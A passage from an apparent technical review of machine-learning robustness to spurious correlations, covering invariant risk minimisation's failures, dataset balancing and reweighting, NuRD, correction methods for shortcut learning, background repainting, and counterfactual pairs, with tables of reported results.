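IRM performed nearly as well as the network trained without colour, even though its training didn't identify colour as the nuisance. But the comparison favoured IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that IRM's settings, including λ, were chosen using accuracy in both the training and test environments, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. A developer with no data from the new environment can't choose λ this way.

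*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) compares 15 methods on the same kind of task and reports a much lower result for IRM. With reversed colours, accuracy was 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM, 21.8% for an adversarial penalty, 22.5% for MMD and 59.9% for the paper's own method. Differences in how the two studies chose their settings probably explain much of the gap between this IRM result and the other study's 66.9%.

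The adversarial penalty's failure also has a more basic explanation. Its adversary tries to predict the environment, but about half the digits are red in every environment, so colour alone does not help it. A network that uses only colour therefore incurs no penalty. A conditional adversary could detect the problem, because the share of red digits *within each label* differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that conditional methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST, but the conditional adversary reached only 22.5% in the 2022 comparison.

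### How a nuisance can pass the test

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Their example, like the photographs of cows and camels, has two binary features. Shape matches the animal 90% of the time in every environment. Background matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's loss in each environment and its output for a cow-like shape. For a camel-like shape, the outputs for grass and sand are swapped and their signs are reversed.

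| Predictor | Output on grass | Output on sand | Loss at 80% match | Loss at 75% match | Loss at 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (exact IRM) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the background more than ordinary training does. Its predictor is too confident when shape and background agree and not confident enough when they disagree. In each training environment these errors balance, so scaling all outputs up or down doesn't reduce the loss, and the penalty is zero. Exact IRM rejects this predictor because it checks each output value separately.

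More environments of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. The gradient changes linearly with how often the background matches, so a predictor with zero gradient in two environments has zero gradient in all of them. IRMv1 still selects the wrong predictor with any number of environments, as long as the background matches more than 72% of the time in each.

All three predictors follow the shape and give the same yes-or-no answers, so the failure affects only their confidence. The failure was also milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

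A penalty on differences in loss between environments would reject the faulty predictor, whose losses are 0.15 and 0.17. V-REx applies such a penalty by adding the variance of the environments' losses to the objective. But if the photographs from one country were blurrier, the shape-only predictor would also have unequal losses, and V-REx would penalise it too.

Limited data cause a further problem for exact constraints. In a finite sample, shape might match the label 74.5% of the time in one environment and 75.5% in another, although the true rate is 75% in both. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which such small deviations rule out every predictor except one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ allows some deviation, but there is no established way to choose λ without test data.

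### How many environments are enough?

The examples so far have a single nuisance. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with many. The signal has the same relation to the label in every environment. The nuisance has d dimensions, each following a bell curve whose average depends on the label and the environment. If the input is a linear function of signal and nuisance, and the representation is also linear, IRM finds the best signal-only predictor only when there are more than d environments.

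A case with d = 2 shows why. Suppose the nuisances are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with a variance of 1. For cows, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the signs are reversed. Neither nuisance has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum is therefore optimal in both and passes IRM's test. It would fail in a third environment where the averages for cows were 2 and −1, because their sum would then average 1 instead of 3.

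In general, each environment imposes one equation on the weights of the nuisances, and d weights can satisfy up to d such equations. When there are too few environments, adding a weighted sum of nuisances that satisfies these equations to the signal gives a lower training loss than using the signal alone, so IRM selects the combined predictor. If the nuisances are predictive enough, even a predictor that ignores the signal can pass IRM's test and have a lower loss than the signal-only predictor.

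Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that two environments would often be enough for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a counterexample for any number of environments. Their predictor uses only the signal for inputs that resemble the training environments. For all other inputs, it uses every feature, as ordinary training would. Very few training examples are in this second group, so the penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as d grows. But in a sufficiently different environment, nearly all examples are in the second group. If the correlation has also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong almost every time.

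This proves that such a predictor exists and that the IRMv1 objective barely penalises it, so a low penalty on the training environments provides no evidence about distant ones. It does not prove that training would find this predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several related penalties, including the variance of the losses.

### Ordinary training as a baseline

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for generalising to new environments, but they had tested them on different datasets and chosen settings in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common benchmark with seven datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best methods of the time. They also argued that a method is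 incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Later results on DomainBed were similar. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracy over five DomainBed image datasets, with settings chosen using only the training environments. Ordinary training reached 63.3%, IRM 61.6%, and GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst environment, 60.9%. The best baseline listed was only 0.3 points ahead of ordinary training. Each dataset has only four or six environments, and photographs probably differ in far more than six ways.

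*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation, which is that the penalty interferes with learning the task and so raises the error everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as the training loss stays optimal. This can help when several models fit the training data equally well, but it can't remove a nuisance that lowers the training loss, such as the background in the cow example, because a model that ignored the background would fit the training data worse.

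Most of this evidence comes from models that classify images or tabular data. Cheng (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, notes that IRM, V-REx and related methods were designed mainly for such tasks, and that none had been adapted to language models that generate text and are fine-tuned with LoRA, a common technique that needs less compute than full fine-tuning.

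### Hidden confounding

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argued in *When Shift Happens* (May 2025) that penalties fail on real data because of hidden confounding. IRM assumes that some relation between input and label stays the same in every environment. This assumption can fail when an unrecorded variable influences both input and label, and its distribution differs between environments. For example, a US state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. Even the relation between income and food stamps can then change from state to state, so the recorded data may contain no invariant relation.

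They illustrate this with simulated data in which Y rises with X within every environment. Environments with a higher average X have a lower average Y, so a model trained on all the data learns that Y falls with X. IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO also learned the wrong direction. A linear model learned the correct direction once it also received summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of X, which served as a proxy for U.

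Reddy and colleagues also compared methods on public datasets about topics such as income, hospital readmission and food stamps.

| Method | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees), ordinary training | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 59.7% | 63.1% |

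It is fairer to compare the penalties with the ordinary neural network than with XGBoost, which is a different type of model. The figures average five random choices of settings, which disadvantages methods that need a well-chosen λ. IRM and V-REx were also much less accurate in familiar environments, so they had trouble learning the task at all, as expected from the 2023 explanation.

The evidence that hidden confounding is the cause is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer it from estimates of how much the data differ between environments, but other causes can produce such differences. Some of the estimates are also impossible. For food stamps, they report that the label and the environment share 2.1 units of information once the input is known. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, or 0.69 nats, so it can't share that much information with anything.

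Their main theorem is also narrower than it appears. It implies that, under hidden confounding, a representation holds the same amount of information about the label whether or not the environment is known. This follows from two inequalities, which the chain rule for mutual information allows to hold together only if both are equalities. The simulation supports the basic argument without this theorem. It shows that a relation can mislead in the pooled data and still be useful once the model has information about the environment.

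If hidden confounding is the problem, recording more variables may help more than a penalty, because some of them may be proxies for U. In the same comparison, XGBoost's accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with only the variables that were clearly causes of the label and 77.0% with all variables. For IRM, the additional variables raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.9%.

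## How can a dataset be balanced so that the nuisance carries no information?

A training penalty competes with the training loss, because using the background still improves predictions. Developers can instead change the data so that the background no longer predicts the animal. In nuisance-randomised data, the nuisance is statistically independent of the label, so cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass. In the cow example, the best possible log loss is then 0.325 nats with or without the background.

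### Collecting, weighting or generating

The thousand natural photographs contain 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. The most direct remedy is to photograph 400 more animals for each of the two rare combinations. If that costs too much, developers can subsample by keeping 50 photographs of each combination and discarding the other 800.

Weighting keeps every photograph but counts some more than others. Training multiplies each example's loss by

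w = p(y) / p(y | n),

the label's share of all examples divided by its share among examples with the same nuisance value. Half of the photographs show cows, but 90% of those with grass do, so a cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A cow on sand gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each of the four combinations then counts as much as 250 photographs.

Developers can also generate the rare combinations, for example by editing sand into pictures of cows. The rebuilt training data for lie detectors, described earlier, similarly includes new answers in which truth and obedience do not coincide.

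Any method has to balance label and nuisance jointly. The natural photographs already contain equal numbers of cows and camels, and of grass and sand, but animal and background are still strongly correlated. Equalising the labels alone can even make the nuisance less balanced, as Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Suppose instead that a quarter of the photographs show cows, all on grass, and the rest show camels, a third of them on grass. Grass then appears in half of the photographs, but its share rises to two thirds when cows and camels are weighted equally.

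### What weighting costs

Large weights make a result depend heavily on a few examples. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. For 900 photographs with a weight of 0.56 and 100 with a weight of 5, it is 360.

Suppose the label and the nuisance each take two values equally often and agree with probability ρ ≥ 1/2. Reweighting the examples to make the two independent gives an average weight of 1 and an average squared weight of 1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)), so the effective sample size is a fraction 4ρ(1 − ρ) of the dataset. Subsampling to make them independent keeps a fraction 2(1 − ρ).

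| Label and nuisance agree | Weight of a rare example | Share kept by subsampling | Effective share with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 40% | 64% |
| 90% | 5 | 20% | 36% |
| 98% | 25 | 4% | 8% |
| 99% | 50 | 2% | 4% |
| 100% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

When the label and the nuisance are strongly correlated, weighting preserves almost twice as much of the effective sample size as subsampling, but both shares approach zero as the exceptions to the correlation disappear. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, neither method can balance the data, and someone has to photograph or generate cows on sand.

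The effective sample size describes the precision of averages, not what a network learns. A large network can eventually classify every training example correctly, and a weight of 5 then has little further effect because it multiplies a loss close to zero. Puli and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that subsampling produces more robust models than weighting, even though it discards data.

### Features that mix signal and nuisance

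If a feature reflects only the nuisance, balancing makes it useless for prediction. But some features depend on both signal and nuisance. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a bear's fur colour, which varies with the animal's surroundings.

Their smallest example has a label Y and a nuisance N that are independent fair coin flips. The model sees only X, which is 1 if Y or N is 1. If X is 0, Y must be 0, and if X is 1, Y is 1 with probability 2/3. The best predictor's average probability that Y is 1 is therefore 2/3 when N is 1 and 1/3 when N is 0, so its output depends on the nuisance even though the data are balanced.

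Puli and colleagues study a version with continuous features. The label y is 0 or 1, the nuisance n follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the model receives

x₁ = y − n + noise with a variance of 9,
x₂ = y + n + noise with a variance of 0.01.

One can think of x₂ as the total brightness of animal and ground, and x₁ as the contrast between them. In the training data, n averages 0.5 when y is 1 and −0.5 when y is 0. In the test data, the correlation is reversed and stronger, with n averaging −0.9 when y is 1 and 0.9 when y is 0.

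The table gives the accuracy of three linear predictors, calculated from these formulas.

| Predictor | Training data | Balanced data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training data | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| Best for the balanced data | 84% | 71% | 46% |
| x₁ + x₂ | 63% | 63% | 63% |

In the balanced data, the nuisance acts only as noise, and the best predictor relies mostly on x₂ because x₂ has so little noise of its own. In the test data, however, x₂ averages 0.1 when y is 1 and 0.9 when y is 0, so this predictor does worse than chance. Held-out balanced data would not reveal the problem, because this predictor scores 71% on them and x₁ + x₂ scores only 63%.

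The sum works because the nuisance cancels out, leaving 2y plus noise. Puli and colleagues call such a representation uncorrelating. A representation z is uncorrelating if, in nuisance-randomised data, the nuisance adds no information about the label once z is known:

y ⊥ n given z.

The pair (x₁, x₂) fails this test because anyone who knew n could subtract it from x₂ and recover y almost exactly. The sum x₁ + x₂ passes because it does not include n, and in balanced data n is independent of both y and the noise.

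### What an uncorrelating representation guarantees

A predictor that estimates the label from an uncorrelating z, using the probabilities in balanced data, has a guarantee across all populations that differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label. In each one, its expected log loss is at most that of a predictor that ignores the input and always outputs the labels' overall frequencies. That baseline is weak, but the best predictor for the balanced data in the table does worse than it on the test data.

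Puli and colleagues also prove which uncorrelating representation is best when one of them makes the others redundant. This means that the others add no information about the label once that representation and the nuisance are known. That representation has the lowest loss of any uncorrelating representation in every population. It also holds the most information about the label in the balanced data, and any uncorrelating representation that holds as much performs equally well. Developers who have recorded the nuisance can therefore search for such a representation with data from a single population.

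The resulting method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), works as follows:

1. Split the training data into several parts. For each part, train a network on the other parts to predict the label from the nuisance, and compute the weights from its predictions.
2. On the weighted data, train a representation z and a classifier that predicts the label from z. A second network, the critic, estimates how much information y and z together hold about n, and the training objective penalises this amount.
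3. Keep the version with the best value of this objective on held-out weighted data.

The splitting is needed because the network in step 1 could memorise the labels of its own training examples. It would then estimate p(y | n) as 1 for all of them. If the labels were equally common, all examples would get the same weight and the correlation would remain.

The penalty in step 2 covers y and z jointly to keep training from getting stuck. A representation of the background alone is useless, but it is still uncorrelating because neither it nor the nuisance predicts the label in balanced data.

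A second version of NuRD replaces the weights with examples from a generative model trained on the same data. Puli and colleagues tested both versions in 2021 on data with the training correlation reversed.

| Task | Ordinary training | NuRD, weighted | NuRD, generated | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two features x₁ and x₂ | 39% | 58% | 58% | 62% (x₁ + x₂) |
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 68% | 75% (best possible without colour) |
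| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | about chance | 90% (trained on balanced backgrounds) |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37% | 61% | 41% | unknown |

For Waterbirds, the nuisance was the outer border of each picture, which mostly shows background, and for the X-rays it was a border outside the lungs. In the X-ray training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one collection of scans and 90% of the healthy cases came from another. The border reflects differences between the collections, such as the scanner. Nobody had to label backgrounds or scanners. Subsampling would have been impossible because almost every border is unique.

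The X-rays were only 32 pixels wide, and Puli and colleagues consider the accuracy too low for clinical use. They suspect the generated Waterbirds pictures were poor because the generative model had only about 3,500 training examples.

### When the input causes the label

Whether balancing works also depends on how the data arose. Schrouff and colleagues prove that two conditions on the original data are sufficient, though not necessary, for it to succeed. The first is that the signal is independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label. The second is that the rest of the input is independent of the label and the signal among examples with the same nuisance value. When both hold, the predictor with the lowest loss on the balanced data has the same loss however the label and nuisance are related. Other predictors can do better in some populations by using the nuisance, but none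 has a lower worst-case loss.

The photographs of cows and camels meet both conditions, as does an experiment with handwritten digits in which each picture had a strip of red or blue noise at the top, and the strip's colour was correlated with the label. Balancing the training data raised accuracy on pictures without this correlation from 71.7% to 88.0%, and accuracy on the worst combination of label and colour from 38.0% to 83.6%. The colour could also no longer be read from the network's representation.

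The first condition usually fails when the input causes the label, as the text of a review causes its helpful votes. To see why, suppose that all reviews of books are positive and all reviews of clothes are negative. Half of each are clearly written, and the share that readers vote helpful is:

| | Books (positive) | Clothes (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | 90% | 50% |
| **Unclear** | 50% | 10% |

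Before weighting, clarity (the signal) is independent of sentiment. 70% of the positive reviews are helpful, compared with 30% of the negative ones. Weighting makes both shares 50% by giving extra weight to unhelpful positive reviews and helpful negative ones. In the weighted data, 40% of the positive reviews are clear, compared with 60% of the negative ones.

Balancing has created a correlation between the signal (clarity) and the nuisance (sentiment). Sentiment alone no longer predicts helpfulness votes, but it still improves the predictions of a model that also uses clarity. Among clear reviews in the weighted data, 79% of the positive ones are helpful, compared with 70% of the negative ones.

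This side effect also interferes with training penalties. For such reviews, Veitch and colleagues recommended penalising any dependence between output and sentiment. A model trained on the original data with this penalty can still use clarity, but after balancing, the penalty discourages that too. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this with Amazon reviews and an artificial nuisance that changed common words. A medium penalty made accuracy steadier across different correlations when they trained on the original data, but less steady when they trained on balanced data. At the same penalty strength, the models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall.

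### Nuisances that nobody recorded

Balancing removes only the label's correlation with the nuisance that developers recorded. Suppose the camera also prints a date on 90% of the cow pictures and 10% of the camel pictures, whatever the background. After the developers balance the backgrounds, the presence or absence of a date still identifies the animal 90% of the time.

Schrouff and colleagues reproduced this with digits by adding a green cross in one of two corners and balancing only the coloured strip. Accuracy was 76.9% on data like the training data, but 64.7% when neither the cross nor the strip was correlated with the label. A penalty on the strip lowered accuracy on the worst group to chance, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone.

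Recording more nuisances helps only up to a point, because each yes-or-no nuisance doubles the number of combinations. Ten of them and a yes-or-no label give 2,048 combinations, many of which will have no examples in a typical dataset.

In real data it can be hard to tell why balancing doesn't fully work. Schrouff and colleagues studied a network that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the nuisance. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average of 83.9%. They tried pretraining the network on ImageNet, in case its representation was poor, but the gap narrowed only slightly. They also tried a penalty on the original data, which should have helped if features mixed hair colour and gender, but it lowered accuracy on the worst group to 14.6%. They concluded by elimination that an unrecorded nuisance was the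 most likely cause, but did not identify it.

### Correcting a model with eight examples per group

Many tests of balancing use datasets with hundreds of exceptions to the correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) examined a harder case that is common in medicine, in which exceptions are few. Four of its five datasets had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures for choosing settings. In the main version of each, label and nuisance agreed 98% of the time, so each of the two rare combinations had eight training pictures and two validation pictures.

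The signal and nuisance in each dataset were:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** a celebrity's expression, and the opacity of a watermark.
- **Blond:** hair colour, and gender.
- **Camelyon17:** cancer in a tissue sample, and the colour cast produced by each hospital.
- **Follicles:** the maturity of an ovarian follicle, and its size. This set kept its natural, weaker correlation and had at least 93 training pictures per combination.

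Delzer and Bender trained one network on each dataset and tried to correct each network with five methods. One method retrains the last layer on a balanced subset. Another, GroupDRO, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the nuisance's direction in the network's activations. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it.

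The fifth method, CFKD, generates new examples. An image generator alters each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label. Many of these pictures show rare combinations of label and nuisance.

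The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and nuisance, where guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
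| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Retraining the last layer did little with eight pictures per combination but worked well on Follicles. In most cases the network had already memorised the 32 pictures in the balanced subset, so those pictures produced almost no loss to learn from, but on Follicles it had classified only 81.6% of the subset correctly. The method's inventors recommend using pictures the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender reused training pictures so that all methods had the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage.

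CFKD had the best average in six of nine tests. Four of the nine used second versions of datasets, in which only one combination was rare. CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. A human would have had to judge four altered pictures for every original. CFKD also failed to improve results on the second version of Camelyon17, where last-layer retraining did best.

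The other four methods need to know which combination each picture belongs to, and the table shows their results when this has been recorded correctly. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer it with SpRAy, a technique that groups pictures by which parts of them influenced the network's answer. In four of the nine tests, they obtained no usable groups. On Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to one of the rare combinations, but only six belonged there. It sometimes found a different pattern, such as black bars at the edge of some tissue images. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to outline the groups by hand. With the inferred groups, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on Follicles, worse than the uncorrected network.

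Choosing settings was unreliable even with correct groups. When a rare combination has only two validation pictures, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and misclassifying one of them lowers the average over the four combinations by 12.5 points. On Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true groups and 86.8% with inferred groups that were almost identical to them. Small differences between methods in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

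### Repainting the background

Image generators have improved greatly since the generated Waterbirds pictures of 2021. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, July 2026) uses three existing models to randomise backgrounds. The first finds the object in a picture from its name, the second traces its outline, and the third paints a new background around it from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". Each training picture gets four new versions, and the test pictures are left unchanged.

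The full method also trains the network to give similar representations to different versions of the same object and then applies GroupDRO. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds and two other datasets of objects in varied settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Last-layer retraining | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
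| MetaShift | 61.3% | 67.1% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
| NICO++ | 74.9% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% |

The gain over last-layer retraining is large on MetaShift but negligible on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds, Yadav and colleagues also trained a network with GroupDRO on the generated pictures without matching their representations. It reached 89.6%, no better than GroupDRO without generated pictures, so most of the benefit on Waterbirds seems to come from the matching. Yadav and colleagues name the quality and variety of the generated pictures as the method's main limitation.

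Repainting the backgrounds of only some pictures can leave a shortcut. Suppose all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, and developers generate only the missing cows on sand and camels on grass. Animal and background are then independent. But if the editing leaves a visible trace, a network can still classify every picture from the background and the trace, because grass means "cow" in an original picture and "camel" in an edited one. Repainting every picture with a randomly chosen background, and training only on the repainted ones, removes this shortcut.

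## What do counterfactual pairs add to training data?

When a developer repaints the background of a photograph of a cow, the original and edited images show the same cow. Balancing the dataset treats them as two separate examples. Training can also use the pairing, because a model that gives the two images different outputs must be responding to the background or to traces of the editing.

### Changing the nuisance or changing the signal

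The counterfactual pairs described so far are nuisance pairs, in which the background changes and the label stays the same. Developers can also make signal pairs, in which an editor turns the cow into a camel and changes the label but leaves the pasture alone.

Adding an edited copy of each of the thousand natural photographs balances the background, whether the edit changes the background or the animal. If it changes the background, half of the cows stand on grass and half on sand. If it changes the animal, there are as many cows as camels on grass.

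Repainting backgrounds and swapping animals have different effects on features that nobody thought about. Suppose again that the camera prints a date on most of the cow pictures. Repainting backgrounds leaves the date correlated with the animal. Swapping the animals removes this correlation too, because the date stays on the picture when the label changes. But swapping also removes the correlation between the label and any part of the animal that the editor forgets to change. If the editor gives the cow a camel's head and hump but keeps its hooves, cow hooves appear equally often under both labels. The hooves then don't help the model predict the label during training, although they are a good sign of a cow.

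| | Nuisance pair | Signal pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The same cow on grass and on sand | A cow and a camel on the same grass |
| **Labels** | Same | Different |
| **Effect on the model** | It stops using what changed | It stops using what stayed the same |
| **Main risk** | The editor overlooks a nuisance, and the model keeps using it | The editor overlooks part of the signal, and the model stops using it |

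Joshi and He (2021) make the same distinction in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*: edits that preserve the label keep a model from being too sensitive to changes, while edits that flip it keep the model from being too insensitive. Nuisance pairs, which preserve the label, can't define a task by themselves, because a constant output satisfies all of them.

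### What one nuisance pair does to a linear model

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, propose a method called noisy counterfactual matching (NCM). In its basic form, it minimises the ordinary training loss subject to the constraint that both members of each nuisance pair get the same output. For a linear model with weights θ, the constraint for a pair x and x′ is

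θ · (x − x′) = 0.

The weights must be perpendicular to the difference between the two inputs in a pair, so each pair ideally removes one direction the model could have used to detect a nuisance.

The earlier network stores shape and background in mixed form, as x = (s + n, s − n). A cow on grass has s = 1 and n = 1, so x = (2, 0). The same cow on sand has n = −1, so x = (0, 2). The difference is (2, −2), so the constraint forces the two weights to be equal. The score is then proportional to the sum of the coordinates, which is 2s, and the background cancels out. The developer doesn't need to label the pair or know how the network stores the background. The labelled examples only have to determine the sign and size of the shared weight.

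Real pairs are less exact. Suppose the editing also makes the cow slightly less recognisable, so that s falls from 1 to 0.8. The difference in shape and background is then (0.2, 2), and the constraint requires the background's weight to be −0.1 times the shape's. In another pair, s rises from 1 to 1.1, so the difference is (−0.1, 2) and the background's weight has to be 0.05 times the shape's. A model can satisfy both constraints only if both weights are zero.

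NCM therefore makes the weights orthogonal only to the r directions along which the pairs differ most, which it finds with a singular value decomposition of all the differences. In this example, with r = 1, the errors of the two pairs partly cancel. The direction is about (0.025, 1), so the background gets −0.025 times the weight of the shape.

Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a new environment, assuming that everything is linear and that environments differ only in variables that don't influence the label. For logistic regression, the average log loss in the new environment is at most the sum of two terms:

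- the loss in the training environments;
- the size of the weights times a measure of how far the new environment shifts the inputs along nuisance directions that the constraint failed to remove.

The choice of r trades one term against the other. If r is too small, some nuisance directions remain, and the bound grows with the size of the shift along them. If r is too large, the constraint also removes part of the signal and raises the training loss. With r = 0, NCM is ordinary training.

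If the pairs are perfect and their differences cover all nuisance directions, the loss is the same in the new environment as in training. Covering them takes only as many pairs as there are directions, provided that no pair's difference is a combination of the others. In a simulation with 20 nuisance variables, a model trained with 20 perfect pairs matched one trained on the new environment. For the same number of nuisance variables, invariant risk minimisation needs more than 20 environments in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear setting, and an environment takes far more data than a pair.

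### Where the pairs come from

The constraint doesn't mention the nuisance, but whoever makes the pairs has to know something about it. Bai and colleagues distinguish four levels of prior knowledge:

- **Level 3, explicit knowledge.** Developers can write the invariance as an equation and build it into the model. For example, chemists know which symmetries a molecule has. This requires no pairs.
- **Level 2, expert knowledge.** An expert can name the nuisance but not express it mathematically. A radiographer knows that a tube on the patient's chest shouldn't affect a cancer diagnosis, and can edit it out or take X-rays with and without it.
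- **Level 1, implicit knowledge.** Nobody knows what the nuisance is, but everyone agrees that two environments differ only in irrelevant ways. A laboratory can then put the same specimens under two microscopes.
- **Level 0, no knowledge.** If one feature causes the label and the label causes another, nothing in the data from a single environment shows which of the two will stay reliable. Bai and colleagues consider robustness infeasible here.

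Level 1 is where pairs have the clearest advantage over balancing, which requires a record of the nuisance.

The researchers tested NCM by training a linear classifier on the output of a frozen CLIP model, and chose settings without data from the test environment. The table shows accuracy on coloured digits, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed in the test, and worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds with 240 pairs.

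| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 11.8% | 70.7% |
| LISA (blends training examples) | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| MatchDG (penalises differences within pairs), counterfactual pairs | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| NCM, counterfactual pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |
| NCM, nearest neighbours as pairs | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| NCM, random pairs | 17.6% | 26.9% |

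On the digits, NCM came close to the 73.0% that the same kind of classifier reached when trained on the test environment, but LISA did equally well without counterfactual pairs. On Waterbirds, NCM beat ordinary training by only 3.1 points. The method and the quality of the pairs both mattered. MatchDG did much worse than NCM on both datasets with the same counterfactual pairs, and NCM did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds when the pairs were nearest neighbours or random. Two pictures matched at random, or because they look alike, can show different birds, so the constraint also removes directions that distinguish the birds.

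Approximate pairs can still help. PACS, which contains the same kinds of object in different artistic styles, has no counterfactual pairs, but NCM raised average accuracy from 93.7% to 95.3% by using nearest neighbours instead. MatchDG also reached 95.3% with nearest neighbours, so the gain came from the pairing, not from NCM's treatment of noise.

### Matched views and the content they share

Pairs can also shape a nonlinear representation, even without labels. A common self-supervised method trains an image encoder on two altered copies of each picture, called views, made for example by cropping the picture and distorting its colours. The encoder learns to give both views similar representations.

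von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove what such an encoder learns under ideal conditions. They divide the hidden variables behind a picture into content c, which both views share, and style s, which may change between them. The encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are two views of the same picture and H is entropy, which is highest when the representations are spread out evenly. The theorem states that g(x) is then an invertible function of c, so it contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else. It makes these assumptions:

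- Content never changes between views, and every style variable sometimes does.
- Content and style together determine the picture, and the picture determines them. Both mappings are smooth.
- Content and style are continuous, and essentially every combination of them can occur.
- The representation has as many dimensions as the content.
- The encoder minimises the objective exactly, with unlimited data.

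The squared-distance term penalizes any g that depends on style, because some pairs of views would then get different representations and the distance would be positive. A constant g would make the distance zero, but the entropy term penalizes it because its entropy is as low as possible. The best solution therefore ignores style and keeps all of the content.

With matched views, style may be correlated with content, or even caused by it. Achille and Soatto's compression theorem requires the nuisance to be independent of the label, so it doesn't cover this case. Matched views supply information that the joint distribution of shape, background and label lacks. The correlation still can't be perfect, because then some combinations of content and style would never occur.

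A representation that ignores a nuisance variable can still predict it if the nuisance is correlated with the content. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried to predict content and style (the nuisance) from the learned representation. When the two were independent, the representation explained essentially all of the variance in content and 7% of the variance in style. When content influenced style, it explained 99% and 80%, because content then helps predict style.

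### Augmentation is a choice of nuisance

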